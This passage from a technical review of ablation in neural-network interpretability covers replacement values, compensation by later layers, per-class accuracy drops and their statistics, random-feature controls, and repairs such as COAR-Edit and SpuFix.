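A dose of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two paired inputs, and −1 gives it the partner's value. If each feeder photo is paired with a copy in which the feeder feature is 0, zero ablation always gives a dose of −1. Setting the feature to 0.4 instead gives −0.68 on the bee at the feeder, where the activation was 2.5, and −0.47 on the hidden hummingbird, where it was 1.5. On a photo with a barely visible feeder and an activation of 0.3, it gives a dose of 1.67, which adds feeder evidence instead of removing it.

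The ranking should use the same replacement as the ablation. For a replacement value $r_j$, gradient times activation becomes $(a_j - r_j)\,\partial y/\partial a_j$. The replacement can also affect which ranking method works best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods that did well with counterfactual replacement values did much worse under zero ablation.

### Zeroing weights, and removing only part of a feature

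In a transformer, each attention head and MLP layer adds its output to a running total. Zeroing this output is therefore the same as deleting the component, and setting it to its mean is the same as replacing the component with a constant bias (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*).

Zeroing the weights of a ResNet-50 filter replaces its output with a constant that may be far from zero, because the batch normalization after each convolution subtracts a stored mean, rescales the result and adds a stored constant. Shah and colleagues ablated filters this way, so the value that replaced each filter's output depended on its normalization settings. Zeroing the activations after normalization is a different ablation, since it replaces every removed filter's output with zero.

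Replacing weights with their matrix's overall mean has nearly the same effect as zeroing them, because a weight matrix usually averages close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a median difference of about 2% in how much the two methods disturbed the output of a small Gemma model.

Partial removal is another option. Shah and colleagues tried halving activations in a small ResNet instead of zeroing the weights, and scores fitted to the halved features also predicted the effects of zeroing. This suggests that their scores don't depend much on how far a feature is reduced. It is weaker evidence about replacing a feature with its mean, which can raise the activation as well as lower it.

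Clipping removes only the positive part of a contribution. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the hummingbird photos contain feeders, removing the entire feeder component would lower the hummingbird logit by 3.6 on those photos and raise it by 1.2 on the rest, because contributions are measured relative to the class average. Clipping lowers the logit on the feeder photos and leaves it unchanged on the rest. This makes clipping attractive as a repair, and Neuhaus and colleagues used it for theirs. But a clipped feature still carries some information, so clipping is a poor way to measure the feature's full effect.

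*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) tested another partial edit on a language model that sorted encyclopedia entries into topics. The edit replaced neurons' activations with their means only when the activations fell in a chosen range. This did less collateral damage than replacing them on every input. For one targeted topic, accuracy on the others fell by 0.27 instead of 0.49. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by less than 0.7, compared with more than 7 for full replacement.

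### Deletion, spoofing and the best constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a feature's value. Deletion is the loss of the information the feature carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the new value, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or create a combination of activations that never arose in training.

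Removing a component's information can affect the loss differently from replacing it with the value from another input. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and two labels, and relies on a single component. If the component's information disappeared and the classifier responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Inserting the other input's value removes the same information about the true input, but it also makes the classifier certain of the wrong label, so the loss is infinite.

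A ranking is meant to measure deletion. Write $M(x)$ for the intact model's output and $M(x;a)$ for its output with the feature fixed at $a$. For a loss $\mathcal L$ that measures the difference between two outputs, the loss gap is

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb E_x\big[\mathcal L(M(x;a),\,M(x))\big], \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a \Delta(a)$$

Optimal ablation replaces the feature with $a^*$. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a smaller gap, and the proof is short. Let $R$ be any such replacement, constant or random. Because $R$ is independent of $x$, one can fix its value, average over inputs to get $\Delta(R)$, and then average over $R$:

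$$\mathbb E_R[\Delta(R)] \ \ge\ \min_a \Delta(a) = \Delta(a^*)$$

An average can't be below the minimum, so zero, mean and resample ablation can't give a value below $\Delta(a^*)$. This bound doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the input. Any excess over $\Delta(a^*)$ must come from spoofing, since the optimal constant gives the model no more information about the input than the other replacements do.

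There is no general formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviours inside language models, runs this for up to 1,000 steps of 20 examples each, checks the loss on separate data every 50 steps, and stops after 150 steps without improvement. This uses up to 20,000 training examples per feature, or about 450 million for all the filters in ResNet-50, so the method makes more sense for a shortlist of features.

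The mean is the optimal constant when everything after the feature is linear and the loss is the squared change in the output. This holds at the final layer if the engineer measures the loss on the logits, so the optimal value for the feeder over all images is its mean, 0.4.

The constant needs to be optimized over a broad reference set, just as the mean needs to be computed over one. The loss gap compares the ablated model with the intact model, including the intact model's mistakes. A constant optimized only on misclassified photos of bees at feeders would therefore settle near the feature's usual value on those photos and preserve the mistake.

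### How much zero ablation distorts a ranking

Li and Janson ablated GPT-2-small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time, on prompts where the model must choose the correct name from two. For each replacement method, they measured how closely the resulting ranking of components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which swapped in values from prompts with different names.

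| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, at least 89% of the gap under zero ablation was due to spoofing. The correlation of 0.590 suggests that spoofing inflates some components more than others, which would distort the ranking. A component can rank highly under zero ablation because zero is an unusual value for it. Counterfactual ablation isn't a definitive measure of importance either, and Li and Janson argue that their own method may be better. Still, most of the improvement in agreement came from switching from zero to the mean, which takes almost no extra work.

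Their experiments were all on language models, so they don't show how much optimal ablation would change a classifier's ranking. I expect replacing a filter's output with zero to do less harm when the filter is followed by ReLU, because that output is often exactly zero on real photos.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compares four replacements in a vision transformer that scored 80.3% on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photos. When a random half of the attention neurons were ablated, accuracy fell to 48.7% with zero, 48.7% with the mean and 47.7% with each neuron's most common value, differences well within the noise. The three constants were probably similar, because most of the attention neurons examined have activations centered on zero. Resampling reduced accuracy to 39.3%, but it took its values from images of random pixels, which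 is harsher than using other photos. The test measured the overall damage from ablating random groups, so two constants could give the same accuracy and still rank individual neurons differently.

The choice of replacement also seems to matter more when more parts are removed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identified the parts of a language model that supported each prediction. Replacing only those parts, which is closer to most debugging, gave results within seven points of each other for zero, mean and resample ablation. When those parts were kept and everything else was replaced, 33% of predictions survived with zero ablation, 5% with mean ablation and 3% with resample ablation.

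Zero was the mildest replacement there, but it can also be the harshest. García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned GPT-2-small to the parts it needed to complete acronyms. With zero ablation, they could remove only about 20% of the model before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33%, leaving only two attention heads and the MLP layers, and validation accuracy was 100%.

Mean ablation can hide the importance of a component whose output is nearly constant. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, used zero ablation after finding that practical versions of mean ablation often distinguished poorly between groups of heads. The study treated a large effect only as evidence that the model needed the heads, not as an accurate measure of what they did. When zero and mean ablation give different results for a feature, its average value probably matters,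 and a constant bias may be enough to replace the feature.

### When later layers compensate

Even with a well-chosen replacement, a feature can look unimportant if later layers compensate for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this compensation in *The Hydra Effect*. They ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts by replacing the layer's output with values from other prompts. They then compared the total effect of each ablation with the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the top answer's logit when all other layers' outputs stay the same.

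The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variance. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout can't be the cause of the compensation.

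If the network compensates for 70% of a removed component's direct effect, a component with a direct effect of 1.0 has a total effect of 0.3 and ranks below an uncompensated component with an effect of 0.4. McGrath and colleagues warn that ranking by total effect doesn't fully reflect how the intact network computes its answer.

Compensation is too irregular to correct for by subtracting a standard amount. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. Even for one head, the amount of compensation varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

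Part of the repair is arithmetic. Language models divide the running total by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after, and the head's direct effect changes by $\Delta D$, the logit changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

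when nothing else responds. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5, and a ratio of 1.02. The logit falls by 0.51 and gains 0.30, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they call this a rough figure. In one head that showed it clearly, rescaling amplified the logits on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the divisor at its original value.

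Ahmad and colleagues argue that the rest may not be a reaction to damage. In October 2026 they studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false. They varied the dose applied to the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. Within the range of natural activations, 68 of these contributions changed roughly in proportion to the dose, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after a loss would stay flat and then jump. Of the 68 directions, 52 were "counterweights", which oppose the main neurons' signal in the intact model and oppose it less when the signal weakens. The researchers chose the directions for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

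Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The difference may come from the intervention, since setting a neuron to its value on the opposite statement doesn't necessarily shrink the running total.

The distinction affects which follow-up experiment is useful. Suppose feature $P$ contributes 1 to the output and has one partner. The table shows how much the output falls for three kinds of partner.

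| Partner | $P$ removed | Both removed | $P$ removed, partner held at its intact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate, with their joint effect capped at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup that contributes 1 only when $P$ is missing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterweight that contributes −0.7 times $P$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

If a feature scores highly but ablating it changes nothing, other features may be hiding its effect, and two tests can help find them. The first ablates the feature together with others. This reveals duplicates, which carry the same information, and backups, which become active when the feature is removed. It misses counterweights, which normally oppose the feature and weaken when it is removed. The second test ablates the feature while holding later features at their original values, which measures its direct effect. This reveals both backups and counterweights but misses duplicates.

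The first column is the relevant one for a repair, because the deployed network will also compensate for the removed feature. The other columns help explain why an ablation had so little effect and what else to remove. Direct effects are also a poor way to rank early features, which mostly act through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

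These measurements all come from language models. A vision transformer rescales its running total in a similar way, so its logits could shift for the same reason. ResNet-50's batch normalization uses stored values after training, so removing a filter can't trigger this kind of rescaling, but its hidden layers can still contain duplicates, backups and counterweights.

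## Measuring what an ablation does to each class

An ablation can sharply reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. In a classifier with 365 equally common classes, removing a feature might lower one class's accuracy by 23 percentage points and leave the others unchanged. Overall accuracy would then fall by 23/365, or 0.06 points, which most people would read as no effect.

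Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the class accuracy drop. For class $k$,

$$d_k = \text{accuracy}_k(\text{intact}) - \text{accuracy}_k(\text{ablated})$$

Ablating a feature gives a vector of accuracy drops, one per class, with negative values for classes that improved. The overall drop is the average of these values, weighted by the number of test images in each class. Zhou and colleagues summarized the vector by its largest value, the maximum class accuracy drop. This is a good way to notice that some class depends on the feature, but it helps to report the class's starting accuracy too, since a class that starts at 20% can't lose more than 20 points.

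Accuracy changes only when an answer changes, so it misses smaller effects that are visible in the margin. In the toy classifier, zeroing the feeder feature cuts the margin on the average hummingbird image from 4.44 to 3.40, but the answer stays the same. Sharma recorded both the fall in each image's margin and the share of answers that changed.

A confusion table shows which classes the network assigns to the images it no longer classifies correctly after an ablation. Its rows are the true classes and its columns are the predicted classes. When the ablation changes an image's predicted class, the image moves to another column in the same row, so the changes in each row add up to zero.

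Ablating features in a language model can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the class, by breaking the format of its answers. It therefore helps to check that wrong answers are still in the required format. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes ablations in three models that accept images and text, using multiple-choice questions about 25 cultural groups. Removing the selected neurons mostly made the models choose other plausible options, and they still answered in the required format.

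### The dispute over selective units

In March 2018, Morcos and colleagues zeroed units (neurons or whole filter outputs) one at a time and compared the rise in a network's overall test loss with each unit's class selectivity. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective filters tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity doesn't reliably indicate a unit's importance, and that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

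Zhou and colleagues replied in June. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. One of its units responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but "youth hostel" lost 23 points and "bedroom" lost 15. An overall drop of 0.2 points means that the changes across all 365 classes add up to a net loss of about 73 points (37 to 110, given the rounding), so these two classes may account for around half of it. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when ablated, while none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

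They also confirmed the earlier finding. More selective units did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the class that suffered most. Both can be true because overall accuracy averages over the classes. If ablating a unit lowers accuracy by 0.4 points in every class, overall accuracy also falls by 0.4 points. That is over six times the overall drop from an ablation that lowers accuracy by 23 points in a single class. Ranking units by their worst-hit class would put the second unit first, and someone debugging a fault in one class usually cares about that kind of unit.

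Selectivity is still an imprecise guide to which class an ablation will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict this class from a unit's selectivity for every class. On units from two networks that the model had not been trained on, it was right 38% of the time, far better than guessing among 365 classes. Selectivity can therefore suggest candidates, but ablation is needed to confirm them.

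### Removing several units for one class

Zhou and colleagues used greedy ablation to see how groups of units support a class. They removed the unit whose removal lowered the chosen class's accuracy most, then retested all the remaining units and repeated the process. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, so choosing ten takes about 2,500 runs over the class's images. Averaged over all the classes, removing five units lowered the chosen class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

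Retesting after each removal lets the method find a backup unit that becomes important only after another unit is removed. It can still miss duplicate units, because removing either one first changes nothing. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a strong example in a digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one pair of units made the network misread more than half of the sixes, though it had read all of them correctly when either unit was removed alone.

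Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a simpler ranking on VGG-16, another scene classifier. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on a class. For "ski resort", the top four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced accuracy on the class from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

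These class figures aren't comparable with Zhou's. Bau and colleagues tested whether the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, and gave the two groups equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, an accuracy of 81.4% means it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. By the earlier definition, class accuracy would drop by roughly 56 points.

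### What later work added

Some of the disagreement came from comparing units in different layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained many small, fully connected networks and removed units in order of selectivity, using their own measure of it. Selectivity poorly predicted the damage across a whole network, but removing the more selective units within a single layer usually did more harm, at least in networks with ReLU.

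This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Later layers tended to have more selective units, but they also had more redundancy, so removing a unit there did less damage. Pooling the layers therefore made selective units look unimportant. However, the relationship between selectivity and importance within layers was weak in networks with batch normalization, which ResNet-50 uses.

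Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tested ten ResNet-50 networks trained from different starting points. They divided each network into four successive modules. Removing the most selective channels first reduced overall accuracy less than removing channels at random in the first three modules, but more in the last. Selectivity is therefore a more promising way to pick candidates near the output, although contributions are just as easy to compute there and also account for the weights.

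Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need selective units by penalizing selectivity in the training loss. A small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about 2 points when selectivity fell nearly to zero. Another ResNet, trained on a small version of ImageNet, gained over 2 points from a reduction in selectivity. So a network can learn to work without selective units, but removing them from a network that already has them may still do harm, because the rest of that network learned to work with them.

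The selectivity formula can also take the results of ablations. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, replaced the mean activations in it with changes in class accuracy:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\max}-\Delta_{\text{rest}}}{\Delta_{\max}+\Delta_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in any class's accuracy when the unit is missing, and $\Delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the average change in the others. In three small image classifiers, the units with the most class-selective activations often did not have the most class-selective effects on accuracy. The ratio can be misleading when some classes gain accuracy while others lose it, because the denominator can then come close to zero. The list of accuracy drops by class is easier to interpret.

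### How much fifty images can show

ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so one image is worth 2 points. If the network gets a share $p$ of a class right on $n$ images, the standard error of that accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy with 50 images, the standard error is about 6.5 points. This uncertainty comes from how well those 50 images represent the class, since running the same ablation on them again would normally give the same answers.

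Two accuracies with errors of this size seem hopeless to compare, but both networks saw the same photos, and most photos get the same result from both. Only the others matter. Suppose an ablation takes a class from 35 correct answers to 30:

| | Right after ablation | Wrong after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 29 | 6 |
| Wrong before | 1 | 14 |

If $b$ is the number of images lost and $c$ the number gained, the drop is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

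$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here the drop is 10 points, with a standard error of 5.1 when each image's result before the ablation is paired with its result after. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different images would give a standard error of 9.5. Pairing only requires saving the model's answer for each image.

Even so, the evidence is weak because only seven answers changed. If an ablation were equally likely to break an answer or fix one, at least six of seven changes would go in the same direction 12.5% of the time. With 200 images and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 2.5 points and the drop would be convincing. Zhou and colleagues had 200 images per scene, so the 23-point drop for "youth hostel" was a net loss of about 46 images, which sampling error can't plausibly explain.

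Margins make better use of a small test set because every image contributes a number, even if the network's prediction for it doesn't change. The same pairing works here, by subtracting the two margins for each image and then averaging the differences.

### Why the largest drop is too large

The worst-hit class out of 1,000 after an ablation is selected for its large drop in accuracy, so some of that drop will be luck. Suppose an ablation has no real effect on any class but changes 4% of the answers, fixing as many as it breaks. In a class of 50 images, about two answers change. Accuracy in most classes moves by a few percentage points at most, but with 1,000 classes there is about a 77% chance that at least one drops by 10 points or more.

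Searching over features as well makes this worse. If the same were true of all 2,048 features in ResNet-50's last layer, the largest drop anywhere would almost certainly be at least 16 points. This estimate assumes the changes are independent, but they wouldn't quite be, because the same borderline photos would keep changing. Even so, a table of the most damaged classes for each feature could show many large drops that are all due to chance.

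An engineer can avoid this bias by using half of the images to find the most damaged class, or to pick the features, and measuring the drop only on the other half. Luck that influenced the choice then doesn't affect the measurement. Bau and colleagues ranked units on training images and measured the drops on validation images. With the top 20 units removed, accuracy averaged 53.0% across all 365 classes, close to chance, so a small group of units does support each class in that network.

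Zhou and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of images for their greedy search, so their figures of 28 and 40 points are probably somewhat too high. Each step chose the unit whose removal did the most damage, and if the search used the same images as the measurement, some of that damage was specific to those images. The "black widow" ablation described earlier has the same weakness. The effects in both cases are probably too large to be due entirely to chance.

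Training images aren't always suitable for ranking features, because a network usually makes fewer mistakes on images it trained on, and there may be too few errors to rank by. This can be avoided by splitting a separate labeled set in half, using one half to rank features and the other to measure the ablation's effect, although each half then has a larger sampling error than the full set.

### Comparing with random features

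A large drop is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because removing *any* 26 neurons might do some damage. The usual control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers.

The music-genre experiment from February 2026 is a good example. The researchers behind *What Do Neurons Listen To?* studied an audio model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. For every neuron, they found the share of each class's clips on which it was active, rescaled the shares to add up to 1, and computed the entropy

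$$-\sum_c \tilde P_c \log \tilde P_c$$

where $\tilde P_c$ is the rescaled share for class $c$. Entropy is low when a neuron is active on few classes. A neuron equally active on two genres and never on the others scores 0.69, and one equally active on all ten scores 2.30. They discarded the least active 5% of neurons, kept the 1% with the lowest entropy, and from these took the neurons most often active on each class.

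"Classical" and "jazz" shared 26 of the resulting neurons. Zeroing them changed how well the model classified several genres, while zeroing 26 random neurons had no effect. In a second test on speech recordings, zeroing 22 neurons shared by "anger" and "happiness" lowered accuracy on both emotions. Accuracy on other emotions changed little, and zeroing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

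The random-neuron control supports the claim that the selected neurons matter, but it could be stricter. The selection favored neurons that were often active on the chosen classes, while many of the random neurons may have been inactive on the same clips, so zeroing them would have changed nothing. A comparison with random neurons that were equally active on those clips would show whether being specific to a class matters beyond being active on it.

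Comparing the selected features with one random set isn't enough, because that set might happen to be harmless. With 19 random sets, features that were no more damaging than random ones would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing more damage than every set. But random sets don't correct for choosing and measuring on the same images. A greedy search picks the most damaging features for those particular images, so its set would tend to do more damage there than a random one even if no feature had a real effect. A careful test needs both random sets and separate images for selecting features and measuring damage.

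Chen and colleagues also used random controls in their July 2026 study, in which a "neuron" is a single weight. They sorted a network's weights by size into ten equal groups, altered one group at a time, and compared the damage with the average from altering ten random samples, each containing 10% of the weights.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding a constant to the largest 10% of the weights lowered accuracy by 45.2 points, compared with 6.3 points for the random draws. Changing the fifth group lowered it by 5.0 points, which doesn't by itself show that those weights matter, because the random draws lowered it by more. The same was true of every group below the fifth. A random draw includes some of the largest weights, which probably explains most of its effect. Multiplying the weights gave a bigger contrast, 74.4 points against 5.1, but the additive test is fairer because multiplication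 changes large weights the most.

They then deleted each group and retrained the rest of the network for 20 epochs. Without the largest 10% of their weights, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance for ten classes. Both recovered from losing any other group. When they divided the top group more finely, they traced the lasting damage to a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights.

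So large weights are important as a group, even though they overlap little with the weights that mattered most individually. Noise may explain part of that mismatch. Chen and colleagues point out that deleting one weight from a large network changes accuracy by hardly more than the noise level, which makes the ranking by damage unreliable, and an unreliable ranking would overlap less with any other. They also measured only overall accuracy, so they could easily have missed a weight that matters to one class in a hundred.

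### When a class improves

Ablations often raise accuracy on a few classes. Zhou and colleagues saw small gains after removing single units, but found no connection between the classes that gained and what the removed unit responded to. With hundreds of classes, some small gains and drops will appear by chance.

Larger gains can be real. In the digit classifier with 20 hidden units, removing one unit raised accuracy on fives by 5.7 points but lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points. The test set has roughly 1,000 images of each digit, so the gain on fives was about 50 images. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had traded errors on a few digits for correct answers on many more. The damaged network may instead have classified more images as fives, which would raise accuracy on fives and lower it on other digits.

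A confusion table can separate these cases. Suppose two different ablations each raise accuracy on "bee" from 70% to 84%, in a test with 50 hummingbird photos and 50 bee photos:

| Photos and network | "Hummingbird" | "Bee" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbirds, intact | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| Hummingbirds, first ablation | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Hummingbirds, second ablation | 33 | 12 | 5 |
| Bees, intact | 9 | 35 | 6 |
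| Bees, first ablation | 2 | 42 | 6 |
| Bees, second ablation | 7 | 42 | 1 |

The first ablation corrected seven bee photos, all of which the network had previously labeled "hummingbird", and made it mislabel only three hummingbirds as "bee". This would be expected if the ablated feature had been false evidence for "hummingbird". The second ablation made the network answer "bee" 17 more times, and 10 of those answers were wrong. Most of the bee photos it corrected had not been labeled "hummingbird" before, so the result suggests a general shift toward "bee" and gives little reason to blame the feature for the network mistaking bees for hummingbirds.

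A gain in a class's accuracy after an ablation is a useful clue when the newly correct images had shared a wrong answer and the removed feature had contributed to that answer. The engineer can check the feature's role by computing its contribution to the gap between the scores of the wrong and correct classes on those images. The gain should also appear on images not used to choose the feature, and be larger than the gains from removing random sets of features.

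The improvement on "country" and "pop" in the audio model may be such a case. The intact model got every classical and jazz clip right, but it could still have mislabeled country and pop clips as classical or jazz. However, the music collection has only 100 clips per genre, so a gain of a few points would be only a few clips.

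## From a ranking to a repair

After ranking the suspect features and measuring how ablating them affects each class, an engineer decides which, if any, to remove permanently. COAR-Edit, which Shah and colleagues built on their COAR scores, reduces most of that decision to a calculation.

### Comparing target and reference examples

COAR's scores estimate how much each component (usually a filter) adds to an image's margin, so ablating a component with a negative score should raise the margin. COAR-Edit compares these scores on a target set $T$ and a reference set $R$. For each component $j$, it computes

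$$t_j = \frac{\mu_j(T)-\mu_j(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2(T)/|T|+\sigma_j^2(R)/|R|}}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the component's mean score over a set, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of its scores, and $|T|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of examples. This is the statistic from an ordinary t-test of whether two averages differ.

To raise the margin on the target examples, the engineer ablates the $k$ components with the most negative values of $t_j$. To lower it, for instance to make a network stop recognizing a class, the engineer ablates the $k$ with the most positive values. The formula doesn't determine $k$, so the engineer tries several values on held-out examples and keeps the one that works best.

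One weakness is that $t_j$ depends on how consistent a difference is as well as how large, and doesn't distinguish helping the target from hurting the reference. Suppose the goal is to raise the target margin, each set has ten examples, and three components have these scores:

| Component | Target mean (standard deviation) | Reference mean (standard deviation) | $t_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 (0.20) | 0.00 (0.10) | −4.2 |
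| B | −0.03 (0.01) | 0.00 (0.01) | −6.7 |
| C | 0.00 (0.10) | 0.40 (0.20) | −5.7 |

Component A is clearly the one to remove, but it ranks last. B ranks first because its effect is very consistent, though tiny. C has no average effect on the target examples and ranks above A only because the reference examples depend on it. With $k=2$, the edit would raise the target margin by about 0.03 and lower the reference margin by about 0.40. Testing on held-out examples would reveal the damage, but changing $k$ wouldn't reorder the list. It therefore seems sensible to exclude components like C before ranking by requiring a clearly negative target mean and a reference mean close to zero.

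### Five edits and their costs

Shah and colleagues used the procedure for several kinds of repair. CLIP, the model in the last row, classifies a photo by comparing it with written labels.

| Edit | Components ablated | Accuracy on target examples | Cost elsewhere | Examples scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved | 10 fence photos, 50 random photos |
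| Waterbirds, worst group | 210 of 22,720 | 64% to 83% | No fall in average accuracy | 10 from the worst group, 10 from the others |
| CelebA, worst group | 26 of 22,720 | 47% to 85% | 5% drop in test accuracy | 20 from the worst group, 20 from the others |
| Ignore a planted trigger | 25 of 2,306 | 37% to 84% | At most 1% on photos without the trigger | 10 photos, with and without the trigger |
| Ignore text pasted on photos (CLIP) | 300 of 82,944 | 51% to 89% | None on photos without text | 25 photos, with and without text (15 in the paper's main text) |

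These are large effects for such small sets of examples, and the edits involved no training. But scoring the features takes a lot of computation. At the 100,000 runs per image used for ImageNet, scoring the 60 photos for the fence edit takes six million forward passes, nearly five times the number of images in the ImageNet training set.

The edits also differ in the labels they need. The fence edit needs only ordinary class labels. Its effect carried over to sketches of the same classes, and ablating 15 filters had a similar effect for "folding chair", "military uniform" and "revolver". The trigger edit requires knowing in advance what the trigger looks like. In that experiment, half of the airplane photos in the training set had a small blue square in the corner, so the network tended to predict "airplane" for any photo with the square. Pairs of photos that differ only in the square isolate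 its effect unusually well. After the edit, the correlation between the network's margins on photos with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92, so its predictions depended much less on the square.

Waterbirds and CelebA need group labels. Waterbirds consists of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). A network can therefore do well on most of the photos by using the background. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, reveals this shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the worst group was blond men.

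Shah and colleagues needed only 20 training photos to score the Waterbirds edit and 40 for CelebA. But they chose $k$ by tracking worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which also needs group labels. Someone who has only those 20 or 40 labels would have to guess $k$ or set some of the labels aside for validation.

The CelebA edit lowered overall test accuracy while raising the average accuracy of the four groups from 84% to 90%. This can happen because the groups are very unequal in size, so when every photo counts equally, a small loss on a large group can outweigh a big gain on a small one. The edit is worthwhile if accuracy on blond men matters as much as accuracy on the other groups, but not if the only aim is to label as many photos correctly as possible.

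Removing too much can also create a new worst group. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) describes a method that changes one weight to weaken a spurious feature. On MetaShift, another image collection with spurious correlations, strengthening the edit at first raised accuracy on every class, but then a different group became the worst, and eventually the model broke down. An engineer choosing $k$ should therefore plot accuracy for every group, not just the one that started lowest.

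### Clipping a spurious component

SpuFix, the repair by Neuhaus and colleagues, leaves the network's features alone and corrects one class's logit afterwards. It uses the principal components of the contributions that two people had marked as spurious. If $\mathcal S_k$ is the set of these components for class $k$, the new logit is

$$z_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = z_k(x) - \sum_{l\in\mathcal S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

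where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the component's contribution relative to the class average. Only contributions above the average disappear. Because the correction applies to a single logit, clipping the feeder component of "hummingbird" can't remove evidence from any other class, which makes SpuFix safer than zeroing a neuron that many classes share.

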